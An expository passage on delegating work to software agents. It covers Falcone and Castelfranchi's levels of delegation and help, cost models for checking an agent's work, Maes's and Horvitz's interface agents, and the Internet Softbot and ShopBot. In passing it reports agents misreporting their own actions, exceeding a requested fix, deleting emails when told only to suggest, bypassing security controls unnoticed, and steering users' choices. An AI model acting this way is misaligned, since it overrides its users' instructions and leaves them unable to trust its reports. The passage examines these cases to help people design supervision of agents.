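Milewski and Lewis distinguish three kinds of performance control, according to when the delegator uses them. Before the work starts, she can set limits. A spending cap would have prevented the huge credit card bill, though not the purchase of an unwanted cheap car. Some interface agents let users set a numerical confidence threshold that the agent must meet before it acts. During the work, she can watch and intervene, as when a coding agent displays each change to a file and waits for approval before deleting anything. Afterwards, she can inspect the result, for example by comparing changed files with the old versions and restoring any old versions she wants back.

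People who use today's agents have arrived at similar methods. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Kim and colleagues (2026) defined 23 kinds of failure using 163,487 Reddit posts about agents, most of them from communities about coding or running language models. They then asked 73 experienced users how they would respond to examples. Among those who had experienced the failure they were shown, 36% of the lasting changes they described were new instructions. Others restricted the agent's permissions or checked its work by hand. One participant had discarded an agent's edits because they went well beyond the requested fix, then made the fix without the agent. This person now states the limits of each task beforehand and reads the changes instead of relying on the agent's summary. Another sets limits on time and repetitions, and stops the agent if it keeps repeating work without progress.

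Monitoring may be least useful for the most severe failures. Across 23 kinds of failure, participants tended to expect the more severe ones to be harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 between severity and ease of noticing. These ratings are opinions, and only 14 to 17 people judged each kind of failure. The pattern is plausible, though, because a person can easily see that an agent is flattering her but may not see it bypass a security control.

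Constant monitoring defeats the purpose of delegating. Baum and colleagues imagine a mail agent that handles dozens of items an hour for a group leader. If she approved each one, she would be doing her own correspondence again. They conclude that most of the effort has to go into specifying the task and inspecting the work afterwards. Neither is enough alone, because she can forbid only what she foresees, and by the time she inspects the log, an email may, for example, have already reached a journalist. They therefore keep some intervention during the work but set the conditions for it in advance. For instance, the agent stops and asks when its uncertainty passes a set level.

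### What exactly changes hands

How much a delegator needs these controls depends on what she delegates. Falcone and Castelfranchi's 1999 paper *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* presents a theory of delegation in which Delegates(A B x) means that A, the client, delegates the task x to B, the contractor. The task is a pair, x = (α, g), where α is an action and g is the resulting state of the world. Delegating an action always includes delegating some result, and delegating a result includes delegating at least one action that produces it, though the client may not know which.

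In weak delegation, A simply makes use of something that B will do anyway. It has six conditions:

- A has the achievement of x as a goal.
- A believes that B has the power to achieve x.
- A believes that B will achieve x in time and, if B is capable of intentions, that B intends to.
- A prefers to achieve x through B.
- A adopts the goal of achieving x through B.
- A has the goal of not achieving x itself.

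The first four conditions make up A's trust in B, and the last two are the decision to rely on B. All six describe A's state of mind, so B doesn't need to know about the arrangement. A researcher who stops searching for new papers because a colleague posts a good list every week has weakly delegated the search to him. She has given him no authority or instructions, and he may stop posting without warning.

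Strict delegation requires an agreement. A asks B to achieve x, B accepts, and both know that B is committed to achieving x for A, knows that A wants it, and intends to do it. This is a demanding standard for a program. Shoham's light switch example makes it seem pointless to ask whether a mail filter "intends" anything, and Falcone and Castelfranchi allow weak delegation to things that have no mental states. In practice, an explicit request at least gives the researcher a record of what she asked for to compare with what she got.

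Delegation differs in how fully a person specifies the task. A researcher delegates a closed task if she spells out every action, as in "run this query on these three databases each Monday and send me the titles". The task is open if she specifies little more than the result, as in "find new work that bears on my project". She can also let the agent decide whether to act at all, by asking it to tell her if anything important appears. People may delegate openly because they are busy, but Falcone and Castelfranchi stress that they often have to, because they lack the local and up-to-date knowledge that a full specification requires. An open task includes planning and choosing, so the researcher needs to trust the agent's judgement as well as its ability to run a search.

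The person must also decide who, if anyone, checks whether the agent succeeded. Falcone and Castelfranchi give four options: the agent itself, a third party, the person, or no one. Leaving the check to the agent is convenient but risky. In 10.3% of the failures that Mittal and colleagues found on Reddit, the agent had misreported its own actions, for example by saying that it had updated a file when it had not. A third party may be more impartial, but someone has to decide how far to trust its verdict, and the same choice arises whenever an agent passes part of a task to another. Having no check can be reasonable when mistakes do little harm.

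In Falcone and Castelfranchi's account, an agent's autonomy increases as the person delegating specifies less, checks less or leaves more decisions to the agent. The same program can therefore have very little autonomy on one task and a good deal on another, depending on what its user asks for.

### Help beyond the request

An agent may try to help by doing more than its client asked, or by doing something different. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish five levels of help, which the researcher's search can illustrate.

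| Level | What the agent does | In a literature search |
|---|---|---|
| Literal help | Exactly the delegated task | Runs the query and sends the titles |
| Overhelp | The delegated task and more, without changing the plan | Also summarises each paper |
| Critical help | Achieves the requested result but changes the action | Rewrites a badly worded query |
| Critical overhelp | Changes the action and also does more | Rewrites the query and summarises each paper |
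| Hyper-critical help | Serves an interest the client had not considered, without performing the delegated action or fully achieving its result | Learns that a rival has already published her experiment, drops the search and sends her that paper |

A program that can only run queries can give only literal help. To give critical help, a program has to infer what the researcher is looking for, detect that her query won't find it, and write another. Each of these abilities gives it another way to depart from her literal request. Falcone and Castelfranchi conclude that the more intelligent and autonomous an agent is, the less quickly and passively it obeys, and the more likely it is to do something its client didn't expect.

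This argument is about what capable agents can do, and their designers can still train them to follow instructions. Mittal and colleagues found that failures to follow instructions, keep to a plan or plan sensibly fell from 31% of reported failures in January 2025 to 21% in June 2026, while models became much more capable. These are shares of reported failures, not failure rates, and the share of reports about agents that wasted time and money or stopped too early grew. Still, the figures give little support to the idea that agents simply become less obedient as they become more capable.

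Clients usually welcome extra help, since the agent means well and they expected some initiative. Falcone and Castelfranchi describe two reasons a client might object. The agent may endanger the client's goals, for instance by changing one part of a plan without considering the others, or by using its own method in the mistaken belief that it will work. It may also exceed its role, and the client can object to that even if the result is good. The students who regretted letting OpenClaw act without a preview objected for the second reason.

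These objections are a reason to decide separately how much to trust an agent with each aspect of a task. In Falcone and Castelfranchi's account, a client trusts an agent more with some aspects than with others and delegates each accordingly. The researcher might let the agent choose its search terms but decide for herself which papers matter.

### When delegation stops paying

Suppose the researcher spends 90 minutes a week on her search and never misses an important paper. The numbers in this example are invented. An agent could do the search, but she would spend 10 minutes a week explaining what had changed in her project and 5 minutes making sure the agent was running properly. In 20% of weeks it would miss an important paper. A 20-minute check would catch three quarters of these failures, and she would then redo the search by hand. Each failure she didn't catch would eventually take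 up 300 minutes of her time, perhaps because she had to rewrite part of an article.

| Average minutes per week | By hand | Delegated, unchecked | Delegated and checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Explaining | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Monitoring | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Checking | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Redoing failed searches (15% × 90) | 0 | 0 | 13.5 |
| Uncaught failures (20% or 5% × 300) | 0 | 60 | 15 |
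| Total | 90 | 75 | 63.5 |

Her best option is to delegate the task and check the result, which saves her 26.5 minutes a week. If the first explanation took three hours, she would recover that time in the seventh week, so on a project with a month left, using an agent would take more time than it saved.

The best choice depends on how much time an uncaught failure would waste. If it would waste L minutes, delegating takes an average of 15 + 0.2L minutes a week without a check and 48.5 + 0.05L with one. She should delegate without checking if L is below about 223, delegate and check if it is between 223 and 830, and search by hand if it is above 830, or nearly fourteen hours. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) lists other features of a task that matter, including how hard a result is to verify and whether its effects can be undone. Verification is awkward here because the agent's list doesn't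 show which papers are missing.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, analyse a general version of this choice. If a worker hands over the whole task, their model puts her cost at

C_a + C_v(s) + (1 − p_a) φ(s) C_w.

C_a is the cost of running the AI, C_v(s) is the cost of checking with effort s, and p_a is the probability that the AI succeeds. φ(s) is the probability that the check detects an error, and C_w is the cost of doing the task by hand. The worker weighs this cost against her benefit from success and her loss from failure. The model has no separate terms for explaining and monitoring, so it slightly understates the cost of delegation.

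In the basic model, each task a person delegates brings the same gain or loss for a given amount of checking, so she should delegate all of her tasks or none. A small change in her skill at checking or in the quality of the AI can therefore switch her abruptly from working by hand to delegating everything. The switch becomes more gradual when Huang and colleagues add a penalty that rises with the amount delegated.

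They also find that a better AI can lead to worse work. If the failure rate of the researcher's agent fell from 20% to 10%, she would lose 45 minutes a week by delegating without a check and 49.25 by delegating with one, so she would sensibly stop checking. She would then miss important papers in 10% of weeks, up from 5% with the worse agent and a weekly check.

That is up to her unless other people also lose time. Suppose that an uncaught failure by the original agent wastes 200 minutes of her time but 2,000 minutes of her laboratory's. She will delegate without checking, because that takes her 55 minutes a week, compared with 58.5 if she checks. If we count the laboratory's loss instead of hers, the unchecked search takes 415 minutes a week, and the laboratory would be much better off if she spent her 90 minutes searching herself.

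Huang and colleagues illustrate their model with a clinician who diagnosed 38 cases with and without AI. With AI, the clinician spent about a third less time per case but diagnosed 39.5% of cases correctly, compared with 44.7% without it. The AI alone diagnosed 36.8% correctly. Huang and colleagues calculated that the clinician detected only about 9% of the AI's errors, and sometimes still misdiagnosed the case after detecting one. Because the example covers only one clinician and 38 cases, it doesn't show how common this is.

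Delegating a task may not even save time. In the content management experiment, Dizon and colleagues timed each task from start to finish, including the time spent wording a request, waiting and checking. Students told to use the assistant as much as possible made about 6 clicks per task and took 47 seconds on average, while those without it made 10 clicks and took 48 seconds. The tasks were so short that describing one could take as long as doing it, and many students seldom used the assistant even when told to.

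Longer tasks leave more room to save time, but experienced people have lost time on those too. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found that the tools of early 2025 made experienced open-source programmers about 20% slower (METR, 2026). In August 2025 it began a second experiment with newer tools and more programmers, but judged the results unreliable, mainly because a growing number of programmers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR thinks their absence probably made the tools look less useful than they were.

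## Interface agents: learning when to act for one user

The students in the content management experiment found that explaining a task can take as long as doing it. An interface agent learns how to help by working beside its user, so she should have less to explain. But she never states exactly what she wants, so the agent has to infer it from what she does and then decide whether its guess is good enough to act on.

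### Working on the same screen

*Autonomous Interface Agents* (Lieberman, 1997) calls a program an interface agent if it can change the objects in a direct-manipulation interface without explicit instruction from the user. The program takes the user's clicks and keystrokes as input and may monitor many of them before it acts.

Henry Lieberman of MIT's Media Laboratory treated autonomy as separate from working in the interface. An autonomous agent, in his sense, runs while the user does something else, or even after she has turned the computer off. A tutoring program that comments on a student's work when she asks is in the interface but isn't autonomous, while a program that emails its user when a web page changes works autonomously outside it.

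Lieberman wanted interface agents to be autonomous as well. Designers were adding menus and options faster than users could cope with, so he thought that an interface with one command for every action would soon reach its limit. An assistant that needed constant instruction would not save much time. In an ordinary exchange with a computer, the user and the program take turns waiting for each other, but an agent that runs alongside the user can keep working while she thinks.

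Working in the interface also lets the user see what the agent does. Lieberman expected people to accept a program as an assistant more readily if its actions looked like ones they could take themselves. He didn't test this, but visible actions in a familiar program are at least easier to supervise than a background process.

### Letizia and the cheap mistake

Lieberman's own example was Letizia, which suggests web pages. It reads the pages a user chooses and builds a profile of her interests from their keywords. Its method, TFIDF (term frequency times inverse document frequency), gives a word more weight if it is common on the page and rare elsewhere. On a page about a jazz festival, "jazz" would get a high weight and "the" almost none. Lieberman described the method as quick but not very reliable.

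While the user reads, Letizia follows every link on her current page, then the links on those pages, and so on. People tend to click deeper along one path, so they can miss a better page a link or two to the side. The search grows quickly, but it stays manageable because people usually leave a page after two or three minutes, and Letizia then starts again from the new one. It uses a separate window to display the pages that match her profile. Lieberman often read about France and sometimes about jazz. If he then opened a calendar of events in Boston, Letizia could show him an announcement of a French jazz festival a couple of links away.

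A bad suggestion does little harm because the user can ignore it without having to accept or reject it, and her own window stays as she left it. Letizia also gets another chance when she moves to the next page, whereas a search engine returns one set of results, and those have to be right. Lieberman therefore thought that an agent like Letizia could reasonably make bolder guesses. But suggestions still take up attention, which he called the user's most limited resource, and he admitted that some people would feel obliged to look at every change on the screen.

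His advice was to "suggest rather than act", and he thought autonomous interface agents worked best where their decisions were not critical. Letizia follows this advice because its program can only show pages. A written instruction is a weaker safeguard. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), a researcher at Meta told OpenClaw in February 2026 only to suggest which of her emails to delete, but it began deleting them.

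### How Maes's agents learned

To handle a user's mail or appointments, an agent has to learn what she does as well as what she likes to read. Maes and Kozierok (1993), in *Learning Interface Agents*, considered two established ways of supplying that knowledge and found problems with both. One was to have users write rules themselves, as they did to sort messages in the mail system Oval. A user had to notice that a rule would help, express it in an abstract language, and revise it whenever her habits changed. The other was to have an engineer build in knowledge of the application and its users, as in UCEgo, an adviser for users of the UNIX operating system. This took a huge amount of work, little of which carried over to other applications, and the agent's knowledge stayed fixed.

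Pattie Maes and Robyn Kozierok's agent starts with very little knowledge and learns from its user. The user must repeat the task often, since otherwise there are no patterns to learn. Users must also differ a good deal in how they do the task. If everyone files mail the same way, an engineer may do better to program that way once. Sorting mail and answering invitations meet both conditions, but most people buy a house too rarely for an agent to learn how they do it.

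The agent has four sources of learning:

- It observes the user and records what she does in each situation.
- It uses her feedback. She may tell it not to repeat an action, or simply ignore its suggestion and do something else.
- It learns from examples that she makes up. She can create a message with only the sender filled in and drag it to a folder, which shows the agent where to put that person's mail.
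- It consults agents that help other people with the same task. Maes added this source in 1994.

Other people's agents are most useful while an agent has few examples of its own. They are an imperfect substitute for those examples because the approach assumes that users behave differently.

The agent learns by memory-based prediction, storing individual examples rather than turning them into general rules. The calendar agent describes each invitation by 32 features of the meeting, any conflicting meetings, and the user's day and week. When a new invitation arrives, the agent calculates its distance from each stored one by adding up the differences between their features. A feature gets more weight if its value has been associated with a particular action in the past.

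The agent then takes the N closest cases, usually five. Each possible action gets a score, which is the sum of 1/d over the cases in which the user took that action, where d is the distance. The agent predicts the action with the highest score and calculates its confidence as

(1 − (d_p / n_p) / (d_o / n_o)) × n_t / N.

Here d_p is the distance to the closest case in which the user took the predicted action. Among the N cases, n_p is the number with that action that lie within a maximum distance, which was 12 in the calendar experiment. d_o and n_o are the same quantities for all other actions, except that n_o is at least 1. n_t is n_p + n_o, and a negative result counts as zero. Confidence is therefore high when most of the close cases match the prediction and any that don't are much farther away.

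The user sets two thresholds. Above the "tell-me" threshold, the agent suggests its predicted action. Above the higher "do-it" threshold, it acts without asking and records the action in a report that she can read later. She can set different thresholds for different actions, such as a higher "do-it" threshold for those that are hard to reverse.

Suppose a professor sets her "tell-me" threshold at 0.3 and her "do-it" threshold at 0.8. The distances in this example are invented.

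| Invitation | Her responses in the five closest cases | Prediction | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A student, Tuesday morning | Accepted at distances 2, 4, 5 and 8; declined at 6 | Accept | 0.92 | Agent accepts |
| The same student, late on Friday | Asked for another time at 3, 6 and 8; accepted at 4 and 5 | Ask for another time | 0.50 | Agent suggests this |
| A journalist | Accepted at 10, 14, 15 and 16; declined at 11 | Accept | 0.04 | Agent leaves it to her |

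For the Friday meeting, asking for another time scores 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/8 = 0.625 and accepting scores 1/4 + 1/5 = 0.45, so the agent predicts that the user will ask for another time. Three cases support this prediction, the closest at distance 3, so d_p / n_p = 3/3 = 1. Two cases support accepting, the closest at distance 4, so d_o / n_o = 4/2 = 2. All five cases lie within the maximum distance, so the confidence is (1 − 1/2) × 5/5 = 0.5.

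A confidence of 0.92 measures how closely the new invitation resembles old ones on features the programmers chose, not the probability that the agent is right. If the professor has just agreed to keep Tuesday mornings free for her own research but hasn't marked them in her calendar, the agent will keep accepting Tuesday morning meetings with high confidence. Old examples eventually drop out of its memory, but she may have attended several meetings by then.

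Kozierok and Maes (1992) saw a version of this problem in *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings*. At a university, people's timetables change often while their general preferences stay much the same. Kozierok and Maes planned to let a user tell the agent which parts of her recent behaviour would soon stop being a good guide. That would help, but she would again have to explain things to the agent.

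### What the prototypes achieved

Kozierok and Maes tested seven calendar agents on an invented research group of a professor, her director and six students. They gave each person a timetable and preferences, mostly taken from real people, and wrote out several months of meeting requests and everyone's responses. The agents then had to predict the responses.

All seven agents made fewer mistakes as they gained experience. Most of their correct predictions came with high confidence and almost all of their wrong ones with low confidence, which the thresholds need to work well. Predictions were easier for one user with unusual preferences. She disliked regular weekly meetings and received many similar invitations one at a time, so her agent had more chances to learn which features mattered. Kozierok and Maes published these results as graphs, without an overall success rate.

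They also twice had the agents find a time for a meeting of the whole group. The first time they chose suited everyone. The second was less convenient for two people, but a check by hand found no better time. Each agent sent the organiser's agent a rating for every possible time and for the importance of every other participant. The professor might not want her agent to send out a score for her director, especially one it had adjusted after watching whose invitations she accepted.

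The group's mail agent learned to file messages and to mark those that needed a reply or further attention. Maes and Kozierok had tested it only with simulated users and gave no figures for it.

The Calendar Apprentice, built at Carnegie Mellon University by Dent and colleagues, instead proposed details of a meeting, such as its place, length and day of the week. A decision tree and a neural network competed to make each prediction. Kozierok and Maes reported that learning assistants of this kind often did better than hand-coded ones. They thought their own method could predict better because it kept the details of every example, though it took more computing time. A decision tree has the advantage that a cautious delegator can read its rules before it applies them.

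The MIT experiments used simulated users, so they could not show that an agent saved anyone work. Maes and Kozierok were just starting to test the calendar agent on people in their own office, and expected real people's inconsistencies to slow its learning. Even a correct prediction may save little time if the professor can answer an invitation in five seconds, because reading a suggestion and agreeing to it may take her just as long. She gains more from actions above the "do-it" threshold, but she doesn't see those in advance.

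### Horvitz's rule for acting, asking or waiting

A user who has to set a threshold may not know whether 0.8 is cautious or reckless. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz showed how to calculate thresholds from the benefits and harms of acting. At Microsoft, he worked on LookOut, an agent for the company's mail and calendar program. Its designers trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. When a user opens a message, LookOut estimates the probability that she will want to schedule something. It can then open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask whether she wants one, or do nothing.

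Let p be the probability that the user has the goal G, in this case to make an appointment. The agent can act (A) or not act (¬A), and she either has the goal or doesn't (¬G), so there are four outcomes. Each has a utility u between 0 and 1. The expected utilities of acting and waiting are

EU(act) = p × u(A,G) + (1 − p) × u(A,¬G)

EU(wait) = p × u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A,¬G).

Call the benefit of acting when she wants it B = u(A,G) − u(¬A,G), and the cost of acting when she doesn't C = u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G). Acting and waiting are equally good when pB = (1 − p)C, so the threshold is

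p* = C / (B + C).

The agent should act if p is above p* and wait if it is below. A threshold of 0.8 implies that C is four times B, meaning that an unwanted action is four times as bad as a wanted one is good. A user can probably judge that ratio more easily than the number 0.8. But she can't apply the formula directly to Maes's thresholds, because Maes's confidence score isn't a probability.

Asking adds a third option, which usually does less harm than an unwanted action but is a little less convenient than a correct one. These utilities are invented:

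| | She wants an appointment | She does not |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Agent asks | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Agent waits | 0.4 | 1.0 |

If the agent couldn't ask, B and C would both be 0.6, so it should act whenever p was above 0.5. If it can ask, it should wait when p is below about 0.29, ask when p is between 0.29 and 0.80, and act when p is above 0.80. At p = 0.6, for example, acting is worth 0.76, asking 0.86 and waiting 0.64.

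If the agent also sent an acceptance to the person who wrote the message, so that an unwanted action had a utility of 0, the threshold for acting without asking would rise from 0.80 to about 0.89. In the original case, if the user disliked questions so much that the values for asking were 0.7 and 0.6, the agent should never ask.

How much harm a wrong decision does depends on the user's circumstances. An unwanted window bothers her more when she is concentrating on something else and less when her screen is large. If she is in a hurry, failing to help may do more harm. Horvitz also found that people take longer to turn to their calendar after a long message, so LookOut waits longer before offering help. If it can't identify a day and time, it shows the relevant week and leaves the rest to her.

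Horvitz gave no figures for how often LookOut guessed correctly, and the rule can't correct a bad estimate of p. Someone also has to supply the utilities. LookOut has default values, which the user can change, or she can set the thresholds directly, as with Maes's agents. If she does neither, LookOut relies on its designers' assumptions about how much a mistake matters to her.

### Shneiderman's objection

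Ben Shneiderman, who had championed direct manipulation since the early 1980s, doubted that people should delegate to such programs at all. He argued that users should be able to predict what an interface will do, control it, and feel responsible for the result. A learning agent makes each of these harder. An agent that has learned overnight may treat the same invitation differently than it did the day before. The user may have to find out what it has done before she can correct it. If it declines a meeting with her director, she has to explain its decision.

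Maes and Kozierok partly agreed. They thought an agent that was sophisticated and autonomous from the start would make its user feel that she had lost control and no longer understood what was happening. But they replied that a learning agent should develop its abilities gradually, which gives her time to learn how it makes decisions. She can wait to delegate anything until she trusts its predictions, and then delegate only a few kinds of action. The agent can explain its actions by showing her similar cases in which she did the same thing.

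Maes also argued against direct manipulation, in which users start every task and monitor every event themselves. She thought untrained people could not keep this up as they did more of their daily business by computer. In a 1995 interview, included in a collection of predictions at Elon University, she said she hoped agents would make people overloaded with information feel "more in control".

Her reply is strongest on control, because the thresholds let users keep any decision they want to make themselves. It is weaker on predictability, because users usually see an explanation from past cases only after the agent has acted, and they can't easily work out from hundreds of stored examples what it will do next. On responsibility, she offers users a report to read. Gradual trust may even make the report less useful, since users have a reason to stop reading it after months of good predictions.

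The two published a debate on the question in 1997. Horvitz took up their disagreement in *Uncertainty, Action, and Interaction* and in his paper on LookOut, and argued for combining the approaches. He did not want designers to patch a bad interface with complicated reasoning, or to give up useful automation for the sake of direct manipulation. LookOut fills in an ordinary appointment form, which the user can correct or close like any other. This meets much of Shneiderman's objection as long as the agent only drafts the appointment.

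### The user's wishes and her attention

An interface agent's main uncertainty is about what its user wants. It can observe what she does, but people do many things reluctantly. If the professor always accepts her director's invitations to 8 a.m. meetings, the agent will learn to accept them for her and may never learn that she would rather decline.

An agent can also influence the choices it learns from. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with Claude Code, a programming agent built on a language model. Where more than one option was reasonable, the agent was randomly assigned one to favour, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. Because the assignment was random, the analysts' own preferences can't explain so high a figure. Maes's agents add a suggestion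 to their store of examples once the user approves it. If she approves suggestions as readily as the analysts did, the agent will partly be learning from its own guesses.

Claude Code, which works beside a programmer on her files, also provides some of the best current evidence on how supervision changes with experience. Its maker, Anthropic, published a study of its use in February 2026. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of work steps to around 9%. These figures reflect what users learn about the agent more than what it learns about them.

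Experienced users both approve more actions automatically and interrupt more often, which Anthropic attributes to a different way of supervising. A new user checks each action before it happens and so has little reason to interrupt, while an experienced one lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. This is much like moving a task above the "do-it" threshold while still monitoring it.

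The figures don't prove that people learn to trust the agent. Programmers who disliked it probably stopped long before their 750th session, so the experienced group may have been more trusting from the start. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints the study, also notes that Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default at the time, so some of the increase may come from users who had always wanted to give the agent more independence and took a while to change the settings.

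Anthropic has since made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans, starting on 14 August 2026. In this mode, a second program checks each action and blocks those it classifies as risky. A high rate of automatic approval therefore no longer shows that users chose it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the company's reasons for the change. Users had been approving 97% of permission requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, but Anthropic suspected that many people approved them out of habit. It tested this by replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The company had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly, and the testers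 were not risking their own files, but the decline within a session suggests that repeated requests make people less attentive.

People rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them, compared with 3% of its requests to carry out a single action. When the agent asks to run a command such as deleting a temporary file, a programmer learns little about whether it has understood her, but she can compare a plan with what she wanted before the agent starts work.

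## Information agents: incomplete knowledge and unwanted side effects

A traveller whose agent reports that the cheapest flight to Boston costs $280 has less to check than Claude Code's user, who can review a plan. She sees only that fare, not any the agent missed, and she may not know what the agent did on other people's computers to find it.

### A type defined by its job

An information agent finds, combines or manages information from many sources. This definition covers only what the agents do, so Nwana could not describe a standard way that they operate.

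He thought that interface agents and collaborative agents had started out as quite distinct types, but that the web had since led both to do the same work. In Pleiades, for example, some agents look things up for the others.

The news filter NEWT falls between an information agent and an interface agent. Its user creates several agents, perhaps one for sport and one for finance, and trains each with examples of articles it should and should not select. The agents select articles by keyword, author and source, and the set of agents changes over time by a method modelled on evolution. NEWT learns from its user much as Maes's calendar agent does, but its mistakes are harder to notice. Someone whose meeting the calendar agent wrongly declines will probably mention it, but the user has no sign that NEWT has dropped an important article unless she goes through the unfiltered newsgroup herself.

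Web crawlers and metasearch engines are on the boundary between agents and other programs. Nwana did not count MetaCrawler as an agent, strictly speaking, although it forwards a query to several search engines and collates the results, which is very close to how he described an information agent's work. However, in *Intelligent Agents on the Internet*, Etzioni and Weld (1995) called search services such as Lycos and WebCrawler "indexing agents" and said they were the most popular agents on the web.

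A person who types a query into Lycos gives the crawler no instructions. The people who run Lycos sent it out earlier, and they are responsible for the load it put on other sites. The user gets an answer from their index, which may be out of date. Nwana thought that keeping an index current was the key problem for information agents that stay in one place. The indexes of 1995 also left out whatever was stored in databases that a crawler could not read as web pages.

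### The Internet Softbot

In *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (1994), Etzioni and Weld describe the Internet Softbot, a software robot they designed to use such databases and services directly. Its sensors are commands that gather information, such as "finger", which lists the people at an institution who match a name, and "netfind", which looks up email addresses. Its effectors are commands that change something, such as those that send mail or move and delete files.

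The user states what she wants, and a planner works out how to get it. The planner's library describes each command by what must be true before the Softbot can use it and what will be true afterwards. Suppose the user wants the email address of the researcher David McAllester. Netfind could supply it but needs his city or institution, so finding his institution becomes a new goal. The Softbot searches bibliographic databases for one of his technical reports, reads the institution from it, and passes that to netfind.

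If a service is down, the planner goes back and tries another route. It may also accept a less direct answer. For example, when the Softbot can't find a graduate student's phone number, it looks for the number of someone in the same office, because one of its rules is that office-mates share a phone.

Planners of this kind are formally guaranteed to find a plan if one exists, and any plan they produce is guaranteed to achieve the goal. Both guarantees depend on assumptions, including that the commands are described correctly. The Softbot composes its steps for each request and changes them as services fail, so its user can't read them in advance, as she could with a script, and has to rely on how well she stated the goal.

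### "Send the budget memos to Mitchell at CMU"

Etzioni and Weld use this request to show how much an ordinary instruction leaves unstated. A human assistant would manage it easily, but the Softbot has to work out which Mitchell at Carnegie Mellon University the user means, which memos to send, where they are, and whether to send them by email, fax or remote printer. It also has to cope if the memos are confidential or Mitchell is out of town.

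The user enters the request on a form, and the Softbot translates it into logic. In the published example, the goal is to deliver every file that is a memo, has the subject "budget" and does not contain the word "draft". This is precise but not quite what a person would mean, because a final memo that mentioned an earlier draft would not be delivered. The user would probably not find out until Mitchell asked for it.

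Identifying the recipient takes more work. Suppose that the Softbot has a record of just one Mitchell at CMU. Its records cover only a tiny part of the internet, so it can't make the closed-world assumption, common in databases, that anything unrecorded doesn't exist. It also shouldn't ask for a full name every time, since a surname such as Satyanarayanan may well identify one person. It therefore runs the finger command at CMU, gets a list of all the Mitchells there, and asks the user to choose only if there are several.

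If she had left out "at CMU", the Softbot would have had to search the whole internet for Mitchells. Before such a search, it estimates the work involved and, if there is a lot, asks her for Mitchell's workplace, city or field. Under Horvitz's rule, LookOut weighs the nuisance of a question against the harm of a wrong action, whereas the Softbot weighs it against the work of finding the answer itself. Etzioni and Weld found that requests worked best when users narrowed the search but left some details open, for example by naming a department instead of a particular machine.

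An assistant might also guess the right Mitchell from an email that arrived that morning, which the 1994 Softbot could not do. Etzioni and Weld write that the Softbot has to deliver confidential memos securely, but they don't explain how it would recognise which memos are confidential, so a careful user would settle that before handing over the task. Which Mitchell she means is a question of fact, but if the Softbot gets it wrong, it sends the budget to a stranger and cannot recall it.

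### Knowing when the search is finished

An agent needs the prices of all the flights to identify the cheapest, so it must be able to tell when its information is complete. The Softbot does this through local closed-world reasoning. After querying SABRE, an airline reservation system, it concludes that it has the price of every flight between the two cities, but it draws no such conclusion about anything else. If the traveller then asks to fly with United, the Softbot can answer without a second query. If it learns of a new flight or a fare increase, it withdraws the conclusion and searches again.

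The traveller can't tell from the answer whether SABRE lists every flight, or whether a fare has changed without the Softbot detecting it. She would need to know which sources it consulted and when. Even then, the answer might rest on a faulty inference, such as one that gives the wrong phone number for a student who has her own line.

*A Scalable Comparison-Shopping Agent for the World-Wide Web* (Doorenbos, Etzioni and Weld, 1997) describes ShopBot, a later agent from the same university. ShopBot started with a description of a kind of product and the addresses of online stores. At each store it looked for a search form and submitted made-up product names to learn what a "not found" page looked like. It then searched for popular products and worked out how the store laid out its listings. Learning a store took 5 to 15 minutes and had to be repeated only if the store changed its pages. Once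 it had learned the stores, ShopBot could query them all at once and list the results by price.

Seven people who were new to online shopping looked for the best prices on four programs. Three used ShopBot, two used their browser's search tools and the addresses of the twelve stores that ShopBot used, and two had only the search tools. The table gives the average for each group.

| | Time | Navigator | eXceed | Word | Quicken |
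|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShopBot | 13 min 20 s | $30.71 | $373.06 | $282.71 | $42.95 |
| Search tools and store addresses | 112 min 30 s | $38.21 | Not found | $282.71 | $41.50 |
| Search tools only | 58 min 30 s | $40.95 | $610.00 | $294.97 | $42.95 |

Groups of two or three are too small to show how much time ShopBot saves in general, though a difference this large is unlikely to be all luck. The people with the store addresses were the slowest, and Doorenbos and colleagues suspect that the tedium of checking store after store also caused mistakes. One of them found no price for eXceed, and the other found a low price for the wrong version. But one of them also found a lower price for Quicken than ShopBot did, at a store that ShopBot had no record of.

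ShopBot made a mistake similar to the one with eXceed. It could not distinguish upgrades from full products, and because upgrades are cheaper, they rose towards the top of its list. Sorting by price brings errors to the top along with bargains. Doorenbos and colleagues planned to give ShopBot a rough idea of what products cost, so that it would flag a price of $1 for the Encarta encyclopaedia as suspicious.

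ShopBot found a product at some stores but could not determine its price. A shopper can check the first result in a minute by opening the store's page, but she would have to repeat the whole search to make sure ShopBot had not missed a cheaper offer. That search took nearly two hours for the group with the same twelve addresses.

### What the agent changes while it looks

A plan that achieves the user's goal may do other things as well. Etzioni and Weld imagine a user who asks the Softbot to bring disk use below 90%. It could succeed by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody had backed up. They proposed that a softbot should have four qualities:

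- Safety: it refuses to make destructive changes.
- Tidiness: it leaves things as close as possible to how it found them.
- Thrift: it limits its use of valuable resources.
- Vigilance: it blocks actions by people that would have consequences they did not intend.

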